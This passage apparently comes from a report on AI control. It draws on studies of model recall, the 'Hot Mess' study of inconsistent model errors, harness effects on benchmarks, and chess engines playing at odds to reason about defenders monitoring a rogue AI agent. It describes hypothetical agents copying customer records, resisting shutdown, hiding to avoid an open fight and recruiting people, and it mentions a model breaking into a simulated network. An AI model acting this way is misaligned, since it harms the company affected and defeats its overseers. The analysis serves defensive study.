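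The results from the three countries differ on the slope but are fairly similar on the level. In Finland and Norway, the top 1% of earners scored one standard deviation higher than median earners, which corresponds to an IQ of around 115, above average but common. Almost no top earners had very low scores, while some men with high scores earned very little, so high ability seems closer to a requirement for top earnings than a guarantee of them.

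*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) followed 48,558 people in Britain and the United States whose ability had been measured in youth. It found no point beyond which more ability stopped helping with work, education, health or social life. Where ability made a difference, the relationship was close to a straight line, and allowing for a curve explained only another 0.1% of the variation on average. Ability explained almost none of the variation in some outcomes and about a quarter (a correlation of about 0.5) in others.

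This conflicts with the Swedish result less than it seems to, because the studies asked different questions. Brown, Wai and Chabris asked how people of a given ability turn out, while Keuschnigg and colleagues asked how able people with a given income are. Suppose law firms hire on ability and then use a lottery to decide which partners get the largest salaries. The highest earners would be no cleverer on average than the other partners, yet every extra point of ability would still improve someone's chance of becoming a partner. The University of Amsterdam (2023) suggested luck and social background as likely reasons for the Swedish plateau, and either could have the same effect as the lottery.

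Pay is a poor measure of what intelligence can achieve because it depends on what others will pay for. As Patel observed of the man who invented the high-pressure steam engine, a person's talent can benefit their country more than it benefits them. Patents more directly measure the ability to find new things. Terviö cites a study in which about 7% of Finnish men with the highest score on a test of visual reasoning were inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median. Discovering an unknown software flaw is similar work, so in this field a clever attacker or defender could expect extra intelligence to help a great deal, even at the top of the human range.

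### Larger gaps and machines

All these figures describe differences between people, and a correlation depends on how much the people differ. If the correlation with intelligence is 0.54 in one group, it would be about 0.31 in a group with half the spread of intelligence and about 0.79 in a group with twice the spread, with everything else the same. Similarly, weight is little help in predicting which of two heavyweight boxers will win, but it helps a good deal when a heavyweight fights a flyweight. A modest correlation among students therefore doesn't show that a much larger gap in intelligence would make only a modest difference.

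The calculation assumes that the relationship stays linear beyond the range of the data, which nobody can check. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability*, which compares childhood test scores with adult finances, found a linear relationship for most people. For wealth, the departures came mostly at the extremes of ability, where there are the fewest people to study. If the slope is zero, as it appears to be for myside bias, a larger gap in intelligence gives no advantage.

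General intelligence is a pattern found in people. Someone who is excellent at Raven's matrices is usually at least decent at number series. AI systems can be far more uneven, as METR found when judgment lagged behind other abilities, and their performance can be inconsistent from one attempt to the next. An AI's score on a human test measures how well it does on that test, but we can't use it to predict performance on other tasks as we would for a person.

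Studies of people also can't measure the effect of anything that hardly varies between them. No participant in these experiments thought a hundred times as fast as another, stayed alert for a month without sleep or worked alongside a thousand copies of themselves. An AI defender might gain more from these advantages than from better reasoning. In the Good Judgment data, frequent updating was the best predictor of forecast accuracy, and an AI defender or attacker could update its forecasts every second.

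Myside bias may transfer least predictably from people to AI models. In people it comes from loyalties, habits and money already spent. A model has none of these by nature, but it learned from the writing of people who do, and its developers then rewarded it for pleasing its users. Whether it favours a side, and whose, depends on that training, and intelligence may predict this as poorly in models as it does in people.

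## Language models and whether they can retrieve and use what they know

A language model that guards a company's network has read far more about computer security than any human analyst. The reading helps only if the model recalls the relevant fact when it needs it and draws the right conclusion. Suppose the model is watching the bookkeeping agent, and the agent starts copying customer records to a server that thieves used two years ago. The model might miss the theft because nothing in its training mentioned that server. It might have learned about the server but fail to connect it with the address in the log. Or it might recall the earlier theft and still decide that this transfer is a backup.

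All three look like the same wrong answer, and most tests of factual accuracy don't distinguish between them, but they need different remedies. More training data would help with a fact the model never learned, but it does little for one it has learned and can't retrieve.

### Facts that models store but don't recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, distinguished facts that a model lacks from facts that it has but can't recall. They asked 13 language models ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, collecting over four million answers.

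To test whether a model had learned a fact, the researchers showed it the text that comes just before the fact on its Wikipedia page, then asked it to finish the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They counted the fact as *encoded*, meaning stored somewhere in the model, if the model got either task right more than half the time. They counted it as *known* if the model, without that text, got each of four questions right more than half the time. Two of the questions were direct, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two were reversed, such as which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

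GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models in the study, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them when they had to answer at once. When they could reason first, which Calderon and colleagues call *thinking*, the failures fell to 11% or 12%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) cut the share of facts not encoded from 85% to 23%, but failures of recall made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

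The definitions account for part of the gap, because a model counts as having encoded a fact after one success out of two, but as knowing it only after four out of four. A model that passed each of the four questions 92% of the time, independently, would be counted as not knowing 28% of the facts. The definitions don't as easily explain why models failed more often on obscure facts and reversed questions. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it could immediately recall 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the obscure ones. Most models also did worse on reversed questions. GPT-5 answered 82.9% of the direct questions correctly and 74% of the reversed ones. With multiple-choice answers, the reversed questions were no harder, so the models could recognise answers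 that they couldn't produce.

Security work often involves recalling obscure facts, or recalling facts in the reverse of the order in which they were written. For example, a manual names a piece of malware and then lists the traces it leaves, but an analyst has to identify the malware from its traces. An attacker can also deliberately choose an obscure method.

In models designed to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall immediately, and only 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. None of the questions required a chain of inference, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mostly helps a model find what it already has, much as people find a word on the tip of the tongue by going over related words. Thinking helped most where recall was weakest, and it cut GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions from 9 points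 to 2. But it takes time and money, and a model has to recognise when it is worthwhile. People have a similar difficulty when a problem requires reasoning but doesn't appear to.

Calderon and colleagues tested the models without search tools, which most working agents now have. Search can supply a fact that the model never learned. It should also help with recall, because a page of results is somewhat like a multiple-choice question, a format the models handled well. The model still has to detect that it may be missing something and come up with a query. Search can't supply unpublished facts, such as which of a company's servers normally make backups at night.

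### Answers that never come out

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, tested three small open models on roughly 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or who made a vehicle, and collected 1,000 answers to each question. It then ranked the answers in two ways. One used only what an outsider could observe, such as the probability the model gave each answer. The other used a simple classifier trained to judge from the model's internal activity whether an answer was correct. Each ranking was scored by how often it placed the right answer higher when a right and a wrong answer were paired.

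One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its number with a BMW engine. Google's Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The list of answers had two right ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Ranking by probability put the right answer higher in three of the pairs, a score of 0.375. The classifier ranked all eight pairs correctly, so the information was in the model, although it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

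On average, the internal ranking scored 40% higher than the best external one. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Meta's Llama, so models vary a good deal in how much of their knowledge their outputs reveal. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it, so asking again doesn't help in those cases. Accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7% when the classifier picked the best of the 1,000 answers, and it would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among them.

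These models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards, and Gekhman and colleagues didn't test larger ones because of the cost. The later study suggests that better models still have the problem, but to a lesser degree. A company that runs its own monitor could use this kind of classifier to retrieve more of what the monitor knows, but only if someone thinks of the right answer and adds it to the list.

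### Using the facts badly

A model can also have all the facts it needs and combine them wrongly. Suppose a model estimates a 20% chance that someone has stolen a login, and the chance of a large transfer that night as 50% if the login is stolen and 5% if it isn't. By the *law of total probability*, the overall chance of a transfer must be 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 14%. If the model gives 30% when someone asks for the overall chance directly, its estimates are inconsistent.

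*Latent Coherence* (2026) checked seven recent models from several developers for this kind of contradiction. The models passed the simple checks, such as whether the probabilities they gave to the possible states of a hidden cause added up to almost exactly 1. But working out the answer from a model's own component figures, as in the 14% above, beat its direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. People are often advised to break a hard judgment into parts, but doing so made these models' answers worse at least as often as it made them better. Longer reasoning didn't predict fewer contradictions, and the two most consistent models reasoned the least.

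### The Hot Mess study

Whether a model's mistakes follow a pattern matters as much to a defender as how many it makes. In a blog post, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that people who fear a superintelligent machine usually assume it would pursue its goal extremely consistently. Humans are apparently the cleverest animals, yet they are "a hot mess" of changing aims and self-defeating behaviour. Sohl-Dickstein asked one group of people to rank animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group to rank them by coherence. The ones the first group judged more intelligent were judged less coherent by the second.

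That survey only measured opinions. In January 2026, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how language models actually fail. They gave a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. *Variance* is how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. An archer whose arrows all land in one spot to the left of the bullseye has a large bias, and an archer whose arrows land all over the target has a large variance. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

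Error-incoherence = variance / error

Error-incoherence runs from 0, when the model makes exactly the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes have no consistent direction. Model A in the table has a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.06, so its error is 0.08 and its error-incoherence is 0.06/0.08 = 0.75.

| Imaginary model | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
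| A | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

Models A and B are equally inaccurate, but most of B's error is a consistent bias in one direction. Model C has only a quarter as much error as either of them and has the highest error-incoherence of the three.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. They used multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software bugs to fix, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They took at least 30 samples per question in nearly all the experiments. According to Anthropic's blog post about the study, these were frontier models in the summer of 2025, so they are now well behind the newest models.

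The clearest result was that errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard questions take longer, which could explain this by itself, so Hägele and colleagues also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was considerably less consistent, though about as accurate. But when they gave the models a larger budget for reasoning, accuracy improved, and consistency improved slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be a sign of inconsistency rather than its cause. That would also fit the recall study, in which models that could think first gave the right answer more consistently.

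Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

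Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to group size, while the bias stayed the same. For model A in the table, averaging six answers would reduce the variance from 0.06 to 0.01 and the error from 0.08 to 0.03, but averaging more answers could not bring the error below 0.02.

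### Disputes over the measure

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that incoherence rises with the length of a task but disputes most of the paper's other claims. It argues that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. Gemma 3's errors, for example, became more consistent with model size on four of the five groups of questions. The essay objects mainly to the word "incoherence", because a model with a tiny variance and an even smaller bias would count as almost completely incoherent even if it were rarely wrong, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent.

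Error-incoherence, which is variance divided by total error, behaves oddly when an answer can only be right (1) or wrong (0). If a model is right with probability *p*, its squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). These add up to an error of 1 − *p*, so its error-incoherence is *p*. A monitor that catches a particular theft nine times in ten therefore has an error-incoherence of 0.9, and one that catches it one time in ten has 0.1. Hägele and colleagues scored each software test in the coding task as passed or failed. Their result for that task therefore partly reflects how often a model passes the tests it sometimes fails, and a high figure isn't necessarily a bad sign.

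The two sides also disagree about why inconsistency should persist. Hägele and colleagues argue that a language model isn't naturally an optimiser, and that almost none of the systems one could build would steadily pursue a fixed goal. The essay replies that almost none of them would produce grammatical English either, yet training reliably produces systems that do. The essay's argument is better because, as with the theorem about keeping options open, counting possible systems is a poor guide to what a company will get when it trains for a particular kind. AI companies are training hard for agents that can keep to a task for days.

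In a response, the researchers' side conceded that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. It also said the study hadn't measured whether a model's errors within a single run agree with one another, an omission that matters a great deal for judging threats.

### Inconsistent threats and inconsistent defenders

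The results are mildly reassuring about a machine that resists being switched off so that it can achieve a goal, since it would have to keep pursuing that goal through thousands of actions. If most of its error is variance, it is more likely to make erratic mistakes than to carry out a scheme. Anthropic's blog post imagines an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear power station but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. Such an accident is as harmful as a deliberate act and may be harder to foresee. Hägele and colleagues add that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting error is bias, and they worry that bias would come to dominate as models become more capable.

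An agent can also be inconsistent between runs but consistent within each one. An agent that steals records in 5 runs out of 100 is inconsistent by this measure, but it could be methodical in each of those five, and one theft is enough to cause harm. The newest models can keep to a long plan when somebody gives them one, as GPT-6.2 Astra did when it broke into AISI's simulated network.

Inconsistency is a problem for a defender, who has to get the answer right on the night of the theft and not just on average. The defender can partly compensate by asking the model several times. If a monitor recognises a theft in 90% of its readings of a log, and the readings are independent, a majority of three readings will be right 97% of the time. If it recognises the theft in only 40% of readings, the majority will be right 35% of the time, which is worse than a single reading. The company could instead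 raise the alarm whenever any of the three readings flags a theft. In the 40% case, that would catch 78% of thefts, but it would also multiply the false alarms.

A defender can easily ask a model about the same log several times, because reading the log doesn't change it. Hägele and colleagues point out that repeated attempts are usually impractical for actions in the world, because the world can't be reset. A defender can take a vote among the model's answers on whether a transfer is theft, but it can't undo the disruption after a shutdown interrupts a hospital's systems. An intruder has the same problem at nearly every step, since a clumsy move may set off an alarm. The defender therefore has a modest advantage in noticing and reasoning, as long as it has time to ask again.

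### Hard medical cases

Despite these weaknesses, AI systems have beaten people at demanding diagnostic work. In October 2026 Microsoft announced a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO (described in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence*, 2026). In MAI-DxO, several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, proposing diagnoses, choosing questions and tests, and debating the results before they settle on an answer. Because the system had to decide what to find out next, its task was much more like investigating an intrusion than answering a quiz question.

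MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% when they could use textbooks and search the internet, and 22% when they couldn't, according to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. Looking things up helped the physicians, but they still did far worse than MAI-DxO, so the main difficulty was probably knowing what to ask and how to interpret the answers. On more ordinary emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

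The comparison is somewhat unfair to doctors, because the physicians were generalists working alone, and hospitals normally send such cases to specialists or teams. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, had criticised Microsoft's earlier version of the test, in which 21 physicians scored 20% without textbooks or colleagues. The new study allowed textbooks, but physicians still couldn't consult colleagues. It was also a simulation, and as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes, it didn't establish whether patients would do better. The panel accounts for only part of the result. Performance depended heavily on which model the agents ran on, and the panel added little in emergency cases, according to Begeek's *DxO* (2026).

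Some evidence comes from outside simulations. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports on a separate study in *Science* by researchers at Harvard Medical School and a Boston hospital. In one example, a patient was getting worse after a blood clot had reached the lungs. The doctors suspected that the medication wasn't working. The AI model picked out a history of lupus from the medical records, and it was right. In this case, the model was better than the doctors at the kind of retrieval and reasoning that a defender needs.

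At 83% accuracy, an AI still misses about one case in six. Diagnosis also tests only how well an AI can investigate when nobody is trying to mislead it, whereas an intruder can delete logs or plant false ones.

### The same model in two setups

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, turn-based puzzles without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the aim and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of them. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the model's scores in two setups. The standard setup lets the model carry forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup preserves its earlier reasoning between moves and compresses long histories so they fit.

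| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Cost | Adapted setup | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The model was the same throughout, so the difference comes from how much of its earlier work it could retrieve. In the standard setup, more reasoning raised the score by 24 points and nearly halved the cost, because the model solved the puzzles in fewer moves. In the adapted setup, more reasoning barely changed the score. Extra reasoning may have been making up for what the model lost between moves.

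Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100%, but only in the adapted setup (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). In the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) credits the earlier model's top score to the *harness*, the software that connects a model to its task. This overstates the harness's role, since a harness can't solve a puzzle on its own, but a third of the points did depend on it.

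A defender who tests a suspect model in a poor setup could badly underestimate what it will do in a better one, which an attacker has every reason to build. Defenders can just as easily overestimate their own models. For example, a company might buy a monitor because of its perfect test score, then start a new session for every log file, so the monitor loses whatever it worked out from earlier files.

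## Chess engines that start without a piece

A better setup raised GPT-6 Astra's puzzle scores without making the model more intelligent. Similarly, extra pieces can improve a weak chess player's results without making the player more skilled. Strong players often give weaker ones *odds* by starting without one or more of their own pieces. If two players score equally when the stronger one starts without a rook, the missing rook makes up for their difference in skill. Chess engines, the programs that play chess, are now far better than any human, so playing them at odds shows how large an advantage in pieces people need against a much more skilled opponent.

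Players measure skill with *Elo* ratings. A master has a rating of about 2200. The two highest titles, international master and grandmaster, usually require at least 2400 and 2500. If one player's rating is *D* points above the other's, that player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A 400-point rating lead gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%. An expected score of 99% requires a lead of about 800 points, and 99.9% requires about 1,200. These figures are rough when the gap is large. In a forum thread started by Blass, *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat*, one contributor warned that the rating system was not designed for differences of 600 points or more.

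### An amateur against Stockfish

In the 2023 blog post *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal asked how much extra material an amateur would need to beat Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess engines. The blogger was rated about 1100 and put Stockfish's rating at 3549. With equal material, the Elo rating formula gives the amateur about one chance in 1.3 million of winning.

| Stockfish started without | titotal's results |
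|---|---|
| A queen | Lost only 1 game in 10 |
| Two bishops | Won 2 games out of 4 |
| A rook | Lost about 20 in a row before a draw, then played about 30 more before a win |
| A knight | Lost every game |

titotal's method was to avoid big mistakes and exchange pieces at every opportunity. Players usually count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. Without its queen, Stockfish started with 30 points against 39, so titotal had 30% more. Once both sides had lost their bishops and knights, the score was 18 against 27, and titotal had 50% more. Stockfish also had fewer pieces left to set traps with.

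By this count a rook is worth only one point less than two bishops, but the results were very different. A rook starts in the corner and usually does little until late in the game. Titotal was therefore playing Stockfish on effectively equal terms in the opening, and had lost most of the advantage by the time the extra rook came into play.

titotal was responding to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting a superintelligent machine to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that the details were pointless because the amateur can't expect to win. The same reasoning would imply that Stockfish beats an amateur without its queen, and it doesn't.

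Readers objected that Stockfish is a poor test because it chooses its moves assuming the opponent will find the best reply. That is sensible in an equal game, but a player who is a queen down can win only if the opponent blunders, and so should make the position as confusing as possible. Stockfish rejects a trap that a perfect opponent would see through, even if an amateur would fall into it nine times in ten.

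titotal's own figures suggest that the readers were right. Scoring 90% corresponds to a lead of about 380 points, so the missing queen apparently made up for a deficit of 2,450 points and added 380 more, or over 2,800 in all. But titotal also quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who says that odds are worth less to weaker players, since they are likely to lose the extra piece again. He values a knight at around 1,000 points when the weaker player is an international master, and perhaps 50 points between average eight-year-olds. A queen should therefore have been worth far less than 2,800 points to someone rated 1100, and the likeliest explanation is that Stockfish played far below its usual strength.

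### Engines built to play from behind

Kaufman later helped a group of volunteers who adapt Leela Chess Zero, a free engine, to play at odds. Their first version used a setting called *contempt*, which makes the engine play as if its opponent were weaker. In March 2024 this version, starting without a knight, lost a match to the grandmaster David Navara with two wins, two draws and six losses.

The volunteers then trained networks specifically for odds games. Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* describes the method. A version of Leela plays between 100,000 and 500,000 games without one of its pieces, against a network that imitates human players. The two never swap sides, so the new network learns both how to play from behind and how humans tend to reply. In December 2024 the retrained program played Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, and won six games,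 drew seven and lost one. Both matches used fast time limits, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). Leela's score rose from 30% to 68% with the same handicap, an improvement of roughly 280 Elo points, although the matches were short. Marcogio9's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024) reports that Leela also beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman by 14 wins to 2, with 2 draws, in slower games of 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move.

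Leela still played worse if it searched too far ahead. An engine explores a tree of possible moves and replies. As an ordinary search continues, it finds better moves for both sides, until it assumes an opponent who misses nothing. Every move then appears to lose, and the engine picks the one that would hold out longest against another engine.

In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) found a remedy. The program keeps improving its own moves for as long as it searches, but it stops improving the opponent's replies after examining them a set number of times. It then keeps the mixture of replies it has found so far, including the mistakes. Joshi tested this search and the ordinary kind at queen odds against the same opponent.

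| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Beyond a certain point, more computation made the ordinary program play worse, while Joshi's version kept improving. The change raised the Leela odds programs' rating against humans online by about 150 Elo points.

The resulting style is the reverse of titotal's strategy. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, an article on the chess site Lichess, shows Leela retreating a knight to a worse square to avoid an exchange, and steering games into unusual pawn formations that few people have practised. Kaufman (2025) explains in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that the side with less material should avoid exchanges because being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. The Lichess article compares Leela's style to rock-paper-scissors.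 A player who chooses at random can't be outguessed but gains nothing from an opponent who always plays rock. Always playing paper beats that opponent but loses to anyone who notices. Leela takes the same kind of risk, so its success against people depends on how well it predicts their mistakes.

### Rook odds in Jerusalem

Most games against Leela are fast ones played online. In a stricter test on 29 November 2025, 19 strong players faced Leela at a Jerusalem chess club. They competed for prize money, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, in a setting that ruled out cheating. Leela ran on a home computer, replied at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once.

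In the 31 games at rook odds, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against players whose ratings averaged 2166. The Elo formula converts that 71% score into a lead of 155 points, so Leela performed like a player rated 2321. Giving up a rook brought a program far stronger than any human down to roughly the level of a good master with plenty of time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* suggests that these players were stronger than their ratings, because 12 of the 17 were between 12 and 23 years old and young players often improve faster than their ratings do.

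Every player who beat Leela at rook odds had an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by Lichess using Stockfish, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. Leela usually wore down its opponent's advantage until one serious mistake made the game close, then won through the opponent's smaller mistakes. The 97% figure comes from only five wins. It also slightly exaggerates the difficulty, because Lichess bases accuracy on how much each move reduces a player's chances of winning, and anyone who keeps a winning position throughout will get a high figure.

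Leela was much more skilled than any of its opponents, but it won 18 of the 31 games. That record would be terrible for a defender that had to win every game to prevent serious harm, but alarmingly good for a machine trying to overcome people who start with more resources.

### What thinking time is worth

Between February and December 2025, Leela played 59 blitz games at rook odds against grandmasters in the world's top 50, winning 39, drawing 11 and losing 9. Most games gave each player 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move. The opponents' ratings averaged 2714, so Leela's score amounts to a performance rating of 2909, almost 600 points higher than at the same odds in Jerusalem.

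Leela moved quickly in both settings, so Kaufman, whose home computers run the programs, attributes the difference to the humans' thinking time. He estimates that the extra time was worth about 600 points, compared with the usual estimate of 500 for games without odds. Over a 60-move game, the players in Jerusalem had 120 minutes each and the grandmasters had 5 minutes each. If every doubling of thinking time added the same amount, each would add about 130 points. But the estimate compares two very different groups of people, and a rook may not be worth the same to both.

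Results for a single player are easier to interpret. By January 2025 the American grandmaster Joel Benjamin had played hundreds of games against Leela, and Kaufman's *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2024) gives his scores at 10 minutes plus 3 seconds a move. Benjamin scored 94% when Leela had no queen, 28% when it had no rook and about 10% when it had no knight. His results were about 210 Elo points better at rook odds than at knight odds, and another 640 points better at queen odds. He then played eight games at knight odds with an hour plus 30 seconds a move, about seven times as long. Leela did poorly on the first day. Its team suspected that Benjamin was seeing further ahead than the program's settings allowed for, and raised its search from 20,000 to 30,000 positions a move. Leela won the remaining games by a margin of one, which Kaufman (2025), in the same discussion,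 said might have been luck. Benjamin still did far better with an hour than with ten minutes.

In the most recent large contest, in March 2026, Leela started without its queen and its opponent without one knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. With 3 minutes each and no extra time per move, Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games. Kaufman then added one second per move, and Leela's performance rating fell by more than 100 points, though many of the players had also had practice by then. Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, won the prize by 20 points to 14, after losing more games than he won on the first day. Nobody else reached an even score at the slower limit. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the games that Leela lost took more than 70 moves on average, which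 is hard to manage on a three-minute clock even with a decisive advantage.

In *Queen for Knight challenge* (Kaufman, 2026), one chess programmer objected that blitz proves nothing because people make silly mistakes when they are short of time. Kaufman agreed that Leela's performance would be several hundred points lower in long games. Another participant pointed out that Leela can't win or even draw at such odds unless its opponent blunders. But blitz shows what happens when a strong player has a large advantage and too little time to use it, a situation many defenders would recognise.

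### Why online results may flatter Leela

By December 2025 the Leela odds programs had played over a million games online. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* sorts some of these games by handicap, rating and time limit, and finds that people do worse than its author would expect from having played Leela. One likely reason is that people who start winning regularly stop or move on to smaller odds, while people who keep losing find it interesting and continue, which raises the share of losses at each handicap. Leela also moves almost instantly, and people tend to copy its pace even when they have plenty of time. A commenter added that players may resign early because the games don't affect their ratings and Leela always accepts a rematch. The author guesses that these effects inflate Leela's apparent ratings by a couple of hundred points.

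None of this explains the results against elite players. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, lost 14–2 in May 2025 to Leela playing without a knight, and that other players in the top 50 had scored only 4% in 80 games. Nakamura expected a rook to make much more difference than a knight, but he also lost 9.5–4.5 when Leela played without a rook.

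### Skill against resources outside chess

titotal's main conclusion survives the better engines, although the numbers don't. Skill can make up for a large disadvantage but not for an unlimited one. Leela can't reliably beat a strong player with a queen missing and enough time on the clock. It even lost to someone who had played about 15 ordinary games of chess, after several attempts, when it started without both bishops and both knights. That player exchanged pieces until Leela had so few moves available that it was possible to check each one for danger.

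A defender can simplify in a similar way. A company that lets its bookkeeping agent use the accounts but not the internet has fewer routes to watch, and doesn't have to be as clever as the agent to watch them. Slowing the agent down also helps, for the same reason that Benjamin did better with an hour. But the extra resources must be available when they matter. Like a rook still in the corner, a security team that can't be reached until Monday is little help on a Friday night.

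The results are less encouraging when the defender is more skilled but the attacker has the better position. With equal resources, a lead of 800 Elo points would give the defender an expected score of 99%. If the attacker already held a login worth 1,000 points, the defender would need a lead of 1,800 points for the same expected score. A login's value can't be measured in Elo points, but the example shows why a capability gap that is decisive in an equal contest may not be enough when the attacker starts with an advantage.

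Chess also leaves out much of what makes real threats hard to stop. Both players can see every piece, and both know that the game has begun. titotal's hopeful case is a rogue AI that people discover early, while they still control its electricity and computers, but an AI that expected to lose an open fight would have good reason to hide. A chess player also can't invent a new piece or persuade the opponent's bishop to change sides, whereas an AI might develop new tools or recruit people. Recruiting people would matter a great deal if power comes mostly from cooperation. titotal accepts that secrets, betrayal and new technology favour the more intelligent side. But the imbalance of resources could be far greater than a queen, and titotal notes that an AI would find it difficult to outthink a missile heading for its servers.

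Finally, chess players can get to know their opponent. Leela's developers had an enormous record of human games to learn from, and the people who beat Leela had usually practised against it. Xiong said that many earlier games at full queen odds had helped him. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes a win with a 250-year-old opening line, much as a weak opponent beat a far stronger Go program by finding its blind spot. In one run of nearly 1,700 games at knight odds, Leela lost only two on the board, one of them to a strong grandmaster who needed almost forty attempts. People defending against a dangerous AI may not get that many attempts, and the AI may not either, since the defenders would learn from a failed attempt what to look for.

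## The Go program that lost to a weak opponent

People who wanted to beat Leela had to find its weaknesses one game at a time. In 2022 researchers automated that search by training a program to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. Their program won nearly every game against KataGo, even though it played so badly that amateurs could beat it.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

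### Why self-play should remove weaknesses

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo*, KataGo's creator explains how the program learns. Its neural network takes a position and estimates which moves are most promising and how likely each player is to win. KataGo then searches ahead by trying the promising moves and likely replies, and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. This usually produces a better move than the network's first guess. KataGo plays huge numbers of games against itself, and training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search chose. The improved network makes the search better, which in turn gives the network better moves to learn from.

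Researchers had good reasons to expect this training to leave no serious weaknesses. When KataGo plays itself, any bad habit gives an equally strong opponent a chance to win, so weaknesses that are easy to find should soon disappear. Mathematicians have proved that idealised forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, and in a game like Go nobody can exploit a player who follows one. Many Go players had practised against KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting a serious flaw.

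### An opponent trained against a fixed copy

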